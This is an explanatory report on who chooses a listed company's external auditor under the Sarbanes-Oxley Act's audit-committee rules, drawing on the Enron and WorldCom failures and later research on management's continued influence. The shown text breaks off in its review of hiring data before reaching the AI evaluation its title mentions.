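# Who hires the auditor: audit committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and what their record suggests for external evaluation of AI developers

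## Who hired a company's auditor before 2002, and why was that a problem?

In an external audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts. Management, the executives who run the company and above all its chief executive (CEO) and chief financial officer (CFO), keeps the books and prepares the financial statements. The auditor checks those statements against the underlying records and publishes an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances under accepted accounting principles. US securities law requires publicly traded companies to obtain such an opinion.

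The main readers of a company's financial statements are its shareholders, who own the company and have few other ways to check what its executives tell them. Banks and bondholders use the same statements to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate, and credit-rating agencies use them to rate the company's debt. A large company's shareholders are too many and too scattered to supervise its executives directly, so they elect a board of directors, which appoints the senior executives and is supposed to supervise them. Some directors are executives themselves. An independent director is not an executive and takes no pay from the company beyond the fee for sitting on the board. An audit committee is a group of directors that oversees financial reporting and the external auditor on the board's behalf.

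For most of the twentieth century, management in practice chose a company's auditor. Loomis, a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, described the American custom in a speech to English accountants, *Audit Committees* (1978). Management had traditionally selected the auditor, sometimes with the board's formal approval, and the auditor dealt with management's people throughout the work. State company law usually did not settle whom the auditor answered to. In England, as Loomis understood it, the auditor answered to the shareholders.

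Managers therefore chose the firm that checked their own figures. Loomis thought independence was the main reason to hire an outside firm, since the company's own accountants could otherwise do the job. An independent auditor is willing to tell a CFO that a sale can't be counted yet, or that a power plant is worth less than the books show. Executives have reasons to resist. Markets expect profits on schedule, and pay that depends on the short-term share price adds to the pressure, according to the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). If the auditor held out, management could hire another firm, so the auditor had to weigh a near-certain loss of fees against a lawsuit or scandal that might never come. No bribe was needed, because accounting rules often allow more than one answer, and an auditor who wanted to keep a client could choose the client's answer each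 time and sincerely believe it.

The custom had sensible grounds too. Executives know the business and have to work with the auditors, and a firm with hundreds of clients risks its reputation if it signs false accounts. How well that risk restrains the firm presumably depends on how much any one client pays.

Shareholders could not easily take over the hiring of auditors. In 1940 the SEC suggested that companies put the auditor's appointment to a vote at the annual meeting, and by 1978 most did, but Loomis considered the vote largely symbolic because shareholders took no part in the selection itself. He said that management in effect selected the board as well, because shareholders signed and returned the voting forms that management sent them.

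Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so researchers who study audit committees use indirect measures. A going-concern opinion is an auditor's statement of substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. Management dreads these opinions, so issuing one suggests that the auditor can stand up to the client. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has published, and it usually means that an audit or review missed something. Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that neither cash nor normal business explains, and researchers read them as a sign of managed earnings.

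### From a fraud in 1938 to the listing rules of 1999

The idea of putting a board committee in charge of the auditor grew out of a scandal at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company. Its audited statements for 1937 showed assets of $87 million, but about $20 million of that, in inventories and unpaid customer bills, did not exist. Neither did $18 million of the year's sales. Top executives had devised the fraud and kept it going for about ten years before it came to light in 1938. In its 1940 report on the case, the SEC recommended that companies set up a committee of directors who were not officers, to strengthen the auditor's independence. The New York Stock Exchange made a similar suggestion around the same time.

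Few companies took the advice at first. General Motors had had an audit committee since 1939, and some banks and insurers had them because statutes required their directors to conduct an audit themselves. A 1970 study found that interest was still not widespread. The practice then spread quickly. Among nearly 900 companies reporting to the Conference Board, a business research group, the share with an audit committee rose from 24% in 1967 to 45% in 1972 and 90% in 1977, according to figures Loomis took from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives.

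Some of the push for audit committees came from the SEC, which endorsed committees of non-management directors in 1972 and from 1974 made companies disclose whether they had one. Some came from a series of revelations that companies had bribed foreign officials. Executives had left the payments out of their reports to the board, and auditors at some companies had come across suspicious circumstances. Loomis thought the truth was more likely to come out if auditors could take their suspicions to an audit committee. Hills (1976), then chairman of the SEC, raised the subject in a letter to the new head of the New York Stock Exchange. The following year the exchange adopted a rule requiring every domestic company with common stock listed there to have, by June 30, 1978, an audit committee made up solely of directors independent of management.

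A weakness of the rule was that the company's own board decided whether a director's other ties would interfere with his judgment. Loomis conceded that nobody, including the SEC, had an agreed definition of independence. He also warned that a committee without a real job would be a misleading façade. In a 1976 survey, only one of about 250 chief executives regarded the relationship with the audit committee as adversarial. Loomis offered this as reassurance, though it could as easily mean that the committees were not doing much.

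In 1978 the accountants' professional body considered telling its members to refuse to give an audit opinion, or to qualify it, when a client had no audit committee. The proposal got a cold reception at a public hearing in Chicago that June, and Loomis had heard that the body was unlikely to adopt it.

In 1987 the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting, known as the Treadway Commission, also argued for strong and independent audit committees. Its sponsoring organisations later published a study of 200 cases of financial-statement fraud between 1987 and 1997. The companies tended to have boards dominated by insiders and weak audit committees that rarely met, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). This is consistent with the theory that weak committees make fraud easier, but the cause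 could also run the other way, because executives who intend to commit fraud have reason to keep the committee weak.

The last step before Enron came in 1998, when the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran the Nasdaq market, sponsored a Blue Ribbon Committee on the effectiveness of audit committees. In 1999 it made ten recommendations, including that listed companies have an audit committee with a written charter and independent members who could read financial statements, at least one of them with accounting or financial expertise. It also recommended that the members ask the auditor how good the company's accounting was, as well as whether it was acceptable.

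New listing rules followed in December 1999. FindLaw's *Memorandum* (2000) summarised them as requiring audit committees to have at least three members, all independent, although Nasdaq let a board keep one member who was not if it explained why. Nasdaq ruled out anyone who had received more than $60,000 from the company in the previous year, with some exceptions. The New York exchange barred directors with a business relationship to the company for three years after it ended, unless the board judged that the relationship did not interfere. The New York rules also required companies to adopt, by June 2000, a charter that made the committee and the board responsible for "selecting, evaluating and replacing the outside auditor". Directors were therefore formally in charge of the choice, but nothing in the rule as FindLaw described it stopped management from finding the firm, negotiating the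 fee and bringing the directors a name to approve.

### Enron

Enron, a Houston company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, had turned from a pipeline operator into a trader of energy contracts. It reported more than $100 billion in revenue for 2000 and declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Its external auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed more than a million pages of documents, interviewed 13 past and present directors, and questioned five of them under oath on May 7, 2002. It published its findings that July.

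Enron's audit committee looked strong. Robert Jaedicke, its chairman for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school. John Wakeham, a British peer, was a chartered accountant who chaired another company's audit committee. The investigators thought only one of the six members in 2001, John Mendelsohn, had limited familiarity with complex accounting. The committee's charter required it to ensure the auditor's independence and approve major choices of accounting principles. Andersen's partners attended its meetings and could speak without management in the room.

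On February 7, 1999, at a meeting in London, Andersen gave the committee a one-page list of areas of Enron's accounting, each rated for risk. Every area had at least one "H", for high. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, had written in his talking points that Andersen was "on board" with the practices but that many "push limits" and that others might see them differently. Another Andersen partner was at the meeting, and that partner's lawyer later confirmed that the committee members had heard this. Jaedicke testified that he remembered being told about complex structures and careful judgments but did not recall the phrase about limits. He said that when the committee asked the auditors privately how they felt, they usually said they were comfortable.

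Both accounts can be roughly true. By the spring of 2002 Andersen was on criminal trial over Enron and had a strong interest in showing that it had spoken up. But the page of ratings did exist, and the members had it in front of them. Andersen also did not recommend any change, so the committee heard a warning and an approval at once. No member objected, asked for a second opinion or pressed for more caution. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001, with the same result. Robert Campbell, a former head of the oil company Sunoco who testified as an expert, told the senators he could not imagine hearing such a thing from auditors and just agreeing.

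The committee's handling of the LJM partnerships is harder to excuse, because here it had a specific task. LJM was a set of investment funds that bought assets from Enron. Enron's CFO, Andrew Fastow, managed and partly owned the funds, so he was on both sides of the deals. The board waived the company's code of conduct to allow this and relied on controls to keep the deals fair, including an annual review by the audit committee. In February 2000 the members received one sheet of paper naming eight transactions, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent 15 to 30 minutes reviewing it with Enron's chief accounting officer. (The board's own internal investigation put the time at 10 to 15 minutes.) A year later they received two pages listing twelve transactions. No member ever asked to see an approval form for any of the deals, though most of the forms were only a few pages long. The second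 list included four vehicles called Raptors, with a combined value of $127 million, which were supposed to protect Enron from investment losses but were backed mainly by Enron's own shares. Directors later insisted that they had known of only three.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron and had helped design some of the structures it then audited. It billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and one other partnership. Jaedicke saw this closeness as a benefit because Andersen could help with complicated deals from the start. He rarely had contact with Andersen outside official meetings, and no other committee member had ever telephoned the firm about Enron.

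Andersen's partners had concerns about Enron that they did not share with its audit committee. On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much profit came from deals with LJM, and decided to stay. The audit committee met a week later, but its members told the subcommittee that they had never learned of Andersen's concerns. In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work. The directors did not know of that either. Whatever the charter provided, somebody at Enron could get an auditor moved without the audit committee knowing.

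Three of the committee's six members had financial ties to Enron beyond their pay as directors. Enron valued that pay at about $350,000 in 2000, more than twice the average at large US companies. Wakeham had a consulting retainer of $6,000 a month, or $72,000 in 2000, which would on its face have failed Nasdaq's test. Mendelsohn was president of a Texas cancer centre that had received nearly $600,000 from Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, in five years. Wendy Gramm worked at a research centre at George Mason University; the university and the centre had received more than $50,000 from Enron and Lay's foundation since 1996. The investigators listed no such ties for Jaedicke, Ronnie Chan or Paulo Ferraz Pereira.

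The directors said in their defence that management and Andersen had deceived them. John Duncan, a long-serving director, testified that more questions from the board would not have averted the collapse, as CNN (2002) reported. The defence was partly true. The fourteen partners' doubts were hidden from the board, and so was the text of a letter in which an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, predicted an accounting scandal. But the senators found that the board had known of and approved much of the risky accounting, and found no support for the claim that directors had asked tough questions. The board's own investigators had already concluded that its oversight had failed.

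### WorldCom

Seven months after Enron, the telephone company WorldCom also filed for bankruptcy. Andersen had been its auditor during the fraud too, but its audit committee failed in a different way. WorldCom's board commissioned three new directors to investigate, and they found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003, *Report of Investigation*). In 1999 and 2000 the finance staff cut reported costs by about $3.3 billion by releasing accruals, money set aside for bills not yet paid, without proper grounds. This raised reported profit by the same amount. When the large accruals ran out, they booked running costs as assets instead. The audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year and did not understand the company's finances well enough to catch the fraud. Andersen rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client but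 never told the committee. Management refused Andersen access to the general ledger and doctored some of the documents it provided, and Andersen did not report the obstruction. The investigators found no evidence that the outside directors knew of the fraud, but Andersen's staff would not speak to them and they saw only some of Andersen's papers. WorldCom's internal auditors, who reported mostly to the CFO directing the fraud, uncovered it in the spring of 2002. The audit committee acted promptly once they reported it.

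### Who hired, who sat, or neither

Andersen may have kept its doubts to itself because management could take the account away. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he answered that "they would not last very long if they did that." The subcommittee recommended that every audit committee have a written duty to hire and fire the outside auditor. Three weeks after the subcommittee's report, on July 30, 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law and made audit committees responsible for the auditor's appointment, pay and oversight. But Enron's committee liked Andersen, partly because it was so close to the business. Even with the sole power to choose, the members would very probably have chosen Andersen again.

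The problem, then, may have been who sat on the committee. The subcommittee also wanted directors with fewer financial ties and a chairman with accounting or financial expertise, and the 2002 Act made companies disclose whether their committee had a financial expert. Enron's committee chairman had ample expertise. Financial ties are a more likely explanation, but the three members without them behaved no differently from the three who had them. Wakeham, who received a monthly retainer, was the only director who told the investigators he had worried that Andersen might be too close to management. Ties on half the committee may have affected all of it, especially on a board where votes were almost always unanimous, but the record is not enough to tell whether they did.

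Perhaps neither explanation goes deep enough. Both committees worked a few hours at a time from material that management and Andersen had prepared, and a committee could still work that way if it had the power to hire, an accountant in the chair and no conflicted members. Enron's committee did not act on the warnings it received, while WorldCom's received none and had too little time to look for any. Two bankruptcies with the same auditor in the same few years are a poor basis for choosing among these explanations. Both inquiries began after a collapse, and neither compared the failed company with a sound one that had a similar committee. By 2001 nearly every large listed company in the country had an audit committee, some of them presumably no more inquisitive than Enron's, and most of those companies did not go bankrupt.

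## What did Section 301 transfer to the audit committee?

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the audit committee responsible for a listed company's external auditor. It amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to give the SEC 270 days to direct the stock exchanges to refuse a listing to any company whose audit committee did not meet certain standards. The SEC did so with Rule 10A-3, which took effect on April 25, 2003, a day before the deadline.

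New York Stock Exchange rules had already made the audit committee and the board formally responsible for choosing the auditor. Section 301 gave that job to the committee itself, added the duties of setting the auditor's pay and resolving its disputes with management, and backed the arrangement with a federal statute.

Rule 10A-3 sets five standards for audit committees. The committee must be directly responsible for the auditor, and all its members must be independent. Employees must have a confidential way to bring it complaints. The committee must be able to hire its own advisers, and the company must pay for the auditor, the advisers and the committee's running costs.

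### Choosing, paying and overseeing the auditor

The rule makes the committee "directly responsible for the appointment, compensation, retention and oversight" of the firm that audits the company. The SEC added retention to the statute's list and explained that the committee's authority includes the power to dismiss the firm. The committee must also have the final say on audit fees and terms.

The auditor reports directly to the committee, which must resolve any disagreement between the auditor and management about financial reporting. If a CFO wants to count a large sale in this quarter and the audit partner thinks it belongs in the next one, the CFO can no longer replace the audit firm, and the partner can take the dispute to the committee, which decides whether her firm keeps the account.

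The SEC also asked for comments on whether the committee should oversee the company's internal auditors, the employees who check its books and controls. At WorldCom, internal auditors had reported mostly to the CFO. Most commenters opposed any SEC action at that time, and the final rule left internal auditors out.

The company must provide whatever funding the committee determines is appropriate, so that the committee doesn't have to ask the CFO for money to pay the auditor. The SEC set no upper limit. Almost everyone who commented on the question opposed one, arguing that the directors' own legal duties and the rest of the board would keep the committee from overspending. At the suggestion of some commenters, the SEC also made companies cover the committee's ordinary administrative expenses.

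The same money pays for lawyers, accountants and other advisers, whom the committee can hire without management's permission. The SEC thought a committee would probably not be equipped to advise itself on every accounting or legal question. But this authority only helps a committee that wants a second opinion, and Enron's audit committee never asked for one.

The committee must set up procedures to receive, keep and deal with complaints about accounting, internal controls or auditing, and a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. The SEC expected that managers would not always report their own questionable practices and that employees might fear reprisals. It let each company design its own procedures. Most commenters who wanted mandatory national procedures were consultants and other firms that sold such services, though several investor representatives agreed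 with them. Such a channel might have brought Sherron Watkins's letter to Enron's directors.

### Who may sit on the committee

Every member of the audit committee must be a director of the company and pass two tests of independence, here called the fee test and the affiliate test. If a company has no separate audit committee, its whole board counts as the committee, and every director must pass both tests.

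Under the fee test, a member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. The ban also covers indirect payments, which include fees to the member's spouse, to a minor child or to a child living in the member's home. They also include fees to a firm that provides the company with accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services, if the member is a partner or executive officer there or holds a similar position.

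The ban covers fees of any size. Nasdaq's earlier rule had allowed payments below a set limit, and companies and their advisers asked the SEC for a similar exception. The SEC refused, mainly because the statute bans "any" such fee. It added that if the sum was trivial, the company could easily find another provider.

Under the affiliate test, a committee member may not be an affiliated person of the company or a subsidiary. This mostly means someone who controls the company, or an executive of another company that controls it. Control is the power to direct management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. A director who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares is automatically treated as not controlling the company. Above 10%, there is no presumption either way, and control depends on the facts.

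A retired airline executive who joins the board of a software company, owns 3% of its shares and receives only her director's fees passes both tests. Another director is a partner in a law firm handling a small lease dispute for one of the company's subsidiaries. He fails the fee test even though he has never worked on the case, because a partner's income can depend on what the firm earns from all its clients.

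A director can also stop being independent without doing anything. The SEC gave the example of a director who is a partner in a law firm that did no work for the company until the company bought one of the firm's clients. The exchanges may let such a director stay on the committee until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first, so that the company can change law firms or replace the director.

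The tests also cover only current relationships, so a CFO who retired last month on a fixed pension could pass both. The fee test doesn't cover lending, stock brokerage or the safekeeping of assets, so an executive of the company's main bank could pass too. The SEC knew about these gaps and expected the exchanges to fill them with stricter rules, including waiting periods for former employees.

The fee test would have disqualified John Wakeham from Enron's committee because of his monthly retainer. It probably wouldn't have disqualified John Mendelsohn or Wendy Gramm, whose ties were donations to a cancer centre and a university, because donations are not fees for any of the listed services. The federal tests alone would probably have disqualified only one of the three members with financial ties.

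### How the rule bites, and on whom

An exchange must refuse to list a company that does not meet the rule's standards and must delist one that stops meeting them, but the company first gets a chance to fix the problem. The SEC thought the exchanges' existing procedures, which include notice, a hearing and an appeal, would generally be enough. Some commenters wanted a fixed limit of 30 or 90 days for fixes, but the SEC left the timing to each exchange.

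The exchanges rely partly on companies to report their own breaches. A company must notify its exchange promptly once an executive officer learns of a material breach, but the SEC did not require regular confirmations of compliance. Delisting makes shares harder to sell, which hurts the shareholders the rule is supposed to protect, so an exchange presumably has good reason to let a company fix the breach instead if it can.

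Section 301 applies to companies of any size with shares or bonds listed on a US exchange. It does not apply to private companies or to companies whose shares trade only through over-the-counter quotation services such as the Pink Sheets. The main exemptions are for foreign governments, pools of assets that have no board of directors, and bonds of subsidiaries whose parent company already complies.

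The SEC gave extra time to form an independent audit committee to companies going public, whose boards often consist mostly of insiders and representatives of venture capital investors. Such a company needs one independent member on the committee when it lists, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. The SEC had first proposed to exempt only one member, for 90 days, but the overwhelming majority of commenters found that too strict.

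The exchanges had to propose their own versions of the rule by July 15, 2003, and get SEC approval by December 1. Most US companies then had to comply by their first annual meeting after January 15, 2004, or by October 31, 2004, whichever came first. Foreign companies, and companies with less than $25 million in revenue and less than $25 million in publicly held shares, had until July 31, 2005.

### Shareholder votes and foreign laws

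The annual shareholder vote on the auditor survived. In the usual American form, called ratification, the committee appoints the firm and the company then asks shareholders to approve the choice. The instructions to Rule 10A-3 (eCFR, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*) allow any vote that a company's governing law or charter requires or permits, but the rule does not require one. The vote is usually advisory, so a committee can legally keep a firm that shareholders have rejected.

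At investment funds, by contrast, the audit committee selects the auditor and the fund's independent directors ratify the choice. A fund with an independent audit committee and a written charter may also skip the shareholder vote on the auditor, under a rule that the SEC moved to keep in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Auditor Vote Skip Rule Without Fanfare* (2026).

In some countries shareholders appoint the auditor, and Rule 10A-3 allows foreign companies listed in the United States to follow such home laws. But if the company recommends a firm to its shareholders, the committee must make the recommendation. Where local law forbids the board to delegate the choice to a committee, the committee must have as much of an advisory role as the law permits. The same applies where a government chooses the auditor or only a court can remove it.

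The SEC saw no conflict in these cases because it read the rule as dividing responsibility between the committee and management, without affecting the powers of shareholders or governments. Its exemptions for foreign companies likewise allowed different bodies to oversee the auditor, as long as management did not. German law puts employees on supervisory boards, and the SEC let non-executive employees sit on the audit committee because they can be an independent check on management. It also exempted companies whose home law provides for a separate board of auditors, if management does not elect that board and no executive sits on it.

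### The duties that make the power usable

To oversee an auditor, a committee has to know what the auditor is doing for the company and what the auditor thinks. Several other parts of Section 10A, the section of the 1934 Act that Section 301 extended, deal with this.

The committee must approve the auditor's audit and non-audit services in advance. Non-audit services are exempt from advance approval if they come to no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year, the company did not recognise them as non-audit work at the time, and the committee approves them before the audit is finished. The committee may let one or more independent members give approvals between meetings, but they must report each decision to the full committee. The Act forbids some services altogether, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and the outsourced internal auditing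 that Andersen did for Enron. The lead audit partner must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay.

The auditor, too, risks breaking the law if it works without the audit committee's advance approval. Rule 10A-2, which Deloitte's *Reports Under Section 10A* reproduces, makes it unlawful for an auditor not to be independent under a list of SEC provisions. One of these concerns the committee's administration of the engagement, as the headings of the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* show.

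The auditor must report to the committee before its audit report goes to the SEC, according to the copy of the federal rule on CustomsMobile. It must list the company's critical accounting policies. It must describe any alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management, the effects of using them and the one it prefers. It must also pass on other important written communications with management, such as a list of errors that management chose not to correct.

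The second item makes it harder for an auditor to give way to the client quietly, because committee members who know the auditor's preference can at least ask why the company chose differently. But the statutory list is about dealings between the auditor and management. On its face, it doesn't cover discussions inside the audit firm, such as the meeting at which fourteen Andersen partners considered dropping Enron.

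### When an auditor leaves

If an auditor resigns, is dismissed or declines to stand for reappointment, the company must report it to the SEC on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* notes that the company can't wait and report the change in its annual report, even if that is due within days. According to the law firm Sidley, a resignation counts from when the company receives notice of it, written or not.

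Under Item 4.01 of the form, the company must state whether the auditor left or was dismissed, whether the committee or the board approved the decision, and whether the auditor's reports for the past two fiscal years contained reservations. It must also disclose certain disagreements with the auditor in that period, according to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The company must then ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, according to an SEC staff interpretation. If the auditor refuses, the company must disclose the refusal.

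The filing requirement discourages companies from firing an auditor over an accounting dispute, because investors may soon read both sides' accounts of the dispute. It applies only to a change of firm, so removing one partner from the work, as Andersen did with Carl Bass, does not trigger a filing.

### When the auditor finds something illegal

Section 10A also contains a duty that Congress created in 1995, seven years before Sarbanes-Oxley. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether one probably occurred and how it could affect the accounts. The auditor must also inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.

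The matter often ends there. But the auditor must report directly to the full board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the financial statements, that neither management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure would probably justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns. Private plaintiffs can't sue the firm over what it says in such a report, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one.

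Auditors seldom reach this stage. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total. The SEC let the rule's paperwork clearance lapse in 2021 because fewer than ten reports a year did not legally count as a collection of information, as it explained in *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) when it asked for the clearance back.

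The SEC believes the duty gives auditors extra leverage to make management correct illegal acts, which is plausible. If the threat of a report works well, there should be few reports, but there would also be few if auditors tended to leave early or avoided reaching the conclusions that trigger the duty. Outsiders can't easily tell which it is, because the SEC keeps the reports confidential, like its investigative records. The duty was already law when Andersen audited Enron and WorldCom, and it did not prevent either fraud.

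### What the rule leaves open

The SEC last amended Rule 10A-3 in January 2008, according to the eCFR as of June 16, 2026, but it has been loosening some related rules. On May 19, 2026, it published two proposals that Perry, Walsh and colleagues describe as part of the SEC chairman's effort to expand US capital markets (*SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026).

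One proposed change would let smaller companies omit the financial expert disclosure required by Section 407 in their first year. Another would exempt them from having an auditor test their internal controls. Foley's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* reports the SEC's estimate that this exemption would affect about 1,596 companies, while Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) describes the affected group as most US-listed companies. A separate proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly would not change their 8-K duties, according to the accounting firm EisnerAmper.

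None of these changes would affect who appoints the auditor. The SEC may also revisit its auditor independence rules, including the one on committee approval. Hohl, an SEC official, said a proposal would come next year at the earliest, according to a 2026 summary by the Center for Audit Quality.

Rule 10A-3 has had a larger gap from the start. It does not prohibit management from running the tender in which audit firms compete, recommending a firm or negotiating the fee. A few commenters asked the SEC to specify which duties would stay with management, but it declined and left each committee to decide how involved to be.

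One committee might therefore write the selection criteria, interview the competing partners and settle the fee, while another might spend twenty minutes on the CFO's shortlist and approve the firm at the top. Both would appear to comply, provided that the members made the final decision. Neither would ever have to hold a tender, because the rule doesn't limit how long an audit firm can stay. The rule also sets no minimum number of committee members, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out, and no minimum time for them to spend on the job.

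The SEC accepted that a committee must rely on management to some degree for information about the company's finances. The committee probably also relies on management to judge the auditor, since the finance staff work with the audit team every week and the directors meet it a few times a year. An exchange can check directors' fees and shareholdings against documents, but it has no comparable way to find out who really picked the audit firm.

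## Who has really chosen the auditor since then, and has it mattered?

Companies publish little about how they pick an audit firm, so researchers have interviewed auditors and committee members, followed audit firms as they competed for a client, and compared hiring records from before and after the rule. Most of their findings suggest that management kept a large role in the choice after 2003. There is less evidence that this made audits worse.

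### What auditors and committee members told interviewers

Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, accounting professors at Boston College and Northeastern University, surveyed auditors in 2000 and again in 2006, once the rule was in force. For the second study, *Auditor Experiences of Corporate Governance in the Post Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, they interviewed 30 managers and partners at three of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most large listed companies. Auditors in 2000 had often described audit committees as passive and ritualistic. Those interviewed in 2006 said committees knew more, asked aggressive questions and met with them more than six times a year on average, up from two or three.

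The auditors saw less change in the hiring itself. They said management was still "the driving force" in appointing or dismissing an audit firm. They knew the law, and one remarked that auditors readily acknowledged it in their engagement letters, the contracts for the audit. Some had seen chief executives become more involved in the choice since the Act. One explained that CEOs were starting to realise how much an audit firm could affect the business. That is plausible, because a stricter audit gives an executive more reason to care who carries it out.

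About half of the interviewees also said that discussions with the committee did not help to resolve disputes with management. Often the auditor and management settled the matter first and then presented the settlement to the committee. Cohen thought auditors preferred this because they need a lot of information from management, and good relations make it easier to get. Wright said such settlements could be a good thing, since no committee can deal with every problem and no rule says it must, but he worried that important disagreements would never reach the committee. Auditors must tell the committee which accounting treatment they preferred, which should help, provided they still disclose a preference after settling.

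Committee members described their own work more favorably. For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), Beasley, Carcello and colleagues interviewed 42 members at US public companies about six areas of that work. Many tried hard to monitor financial reporting and avoided joining committees that existed for show. But Beasley and colleagues qualified that picture in all six areas and found some ceremony alongside real monitoring.

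Some of the difference between the two groups probably comes from which part of the process each one sees. An audit partner works with the finance staff and usually knows who first called about a tender. A director joins when there is a shortlist and remembers, correctly, that the committee discussed it and voted. The researchers also asked the two groups different things. Cohen and colleagues asked who had the most influence over hiring and firing, while Beasley and colleagues asked about the committee's work as a whole. A committee can be diligent about the accounts and still defer to the CFO on the choice of audit firm.

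Both groups also had reasons to slant their answers. Committee members have a legal duty to choose the auditor, and few would tell an interviewer that they leave it to somebody else. Those who agree to a long interview about their committee are presumably among the more conscientious. Auditors have less to lose by saying that management decides, but a partner who spends her time courting CFOs may overrate their importance, and one who has lost a client may prefer to blame its management. The auditors are still the better witnesses on who drives the appointment. Michael Cook, a former chief executive of Deloitte & Touche who chaired the audit committees of Eli Lilly and Comcast, partly supported them by agreeing that some companies had resisted giving the board more of this power, though he was talking about companies other than those he served.

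The auditors' account has not changed much since. The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarises a more recent study, based on interviews with 21 Big Four partners who averaged 26.8 years of experience. The partners generally saw committees as more diligent, independent and technically able than in earlier eras, and spoke more often with the committee's chair between formal meetings. But they still thought the CEO or CFO often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor. Auditors also typically settled contentious accounting issues with management before those issues reached the committee.

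US auditors must now describe in their public report the "critical audit matters", roughly the parts of the audit that required the hardest judgments. These partners said the requirement has led to more discussion with committees, but that some committees have pushed to limit the wording to protect sensitive information. Even an independent committee may therefore resist telling shareholders more. The partners also said that committees often rely on their auditors to teach them about cybersecurity, where the committees' own expertise is frequently limited. This leaves those committees in a weak position to judge the auditors' work on the subject.

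Most of the 21 partners had presumably started work before 2002, so they could compare the two periods, though they may also have held on to old impressions. Their answers agree closely with those from 2006, but they aren't a fully independent check because both groups were senior people at the same few firms.

### Inside the tenders

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013), by contrast, is a field study of a single tender. The company invited proposals from audit firms when its lead audit partner was due to rotate off the account. Recent legislation had made the audit committee responsible for choosing the auditor.

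The competing firms focused on management, each trying to stand out by repeatedly showing how responsive and committed it would be to the executives whose accounts it would have to check. The audit committee then delegated the appointment to management. The company did change audit firms, so the tender was more than a formality to keep the old one, but management controlled much of the selection process.

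The study covers a single company, and nobody can say how typical it was. Companies that let researchers follow their tenders are probably not the ones most embarrassed by them, so any bias may well be towards the better cases. The study also has an advantage over the interviews because it covers how the bidders behaved during the contest. They had money at stake and good reason to work out who would decide, and they concluded that it was management.

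A natural remedy would be to prescribe how companies choose their auditors. Some European rules go further than Rule 10A-3 and force companies to change audit firms periodically. In *The Auditor Selection Process*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Antwerp, Vandennieuwenhuysen (2024) examined how eight large Dutch companies had chosen their auditors. Under pressure from regulators, investors and the press, the companies set up a visibly proper process. They followed best-practice guidelines, some issued by the audit firms themselves, and rated the bidders on scorecards.

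The scorecards served mainly to make the process look formal. The companies chose auditors largely on personal fit and on whether they expected a productive working relationship. Management took part in every step and had a lot of influence because it would have to work with the auditors every day, while the committee's role was limited. Eight companies in one country are a small sample, but in these cases the prescribed steps did not keep management out of the decision.

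European committee chairs described the same kind of process more favourably in Tapestry Networks' *The audit tender process* (2024), a report on discussions within their network. They said the committee starts the process by recommending a tender to the full board, and has authority over what follows. Management helps the committee write the request for proposals and the criteria for judging them, and gives the bidding firms the data they need. The committee and key managers meet the bidding teams, and the committee recommends its top two choices to the board.

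The chairs' account and Vandennieuwenhuysen's can both be true of the same tender, because the people who write the criteria, hand out the data and sit in on the presentations can influence the result a good deal before anyone votes.

### What the hiring records show

A handful of tenders can't show how common management's influence is. Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Lennox and Mauler (2015), in *Management Influence on Auditor Selection and Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence*, looked for signs of it in 2,145 appointments of Big Four firms between 1995 and 2009. They identified management affiliates, executives who used to work for one of those firms. If audit committees had really taken over the choice, an audit firm should have lost much of any advantage it had as the CFO's former employer.

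When one of a company's executives had worked for an audit firm, that firm won the appointment almost as often after the rule as before it. The rate was 47.8% before and 47.3% (52 of 110 cases) after.

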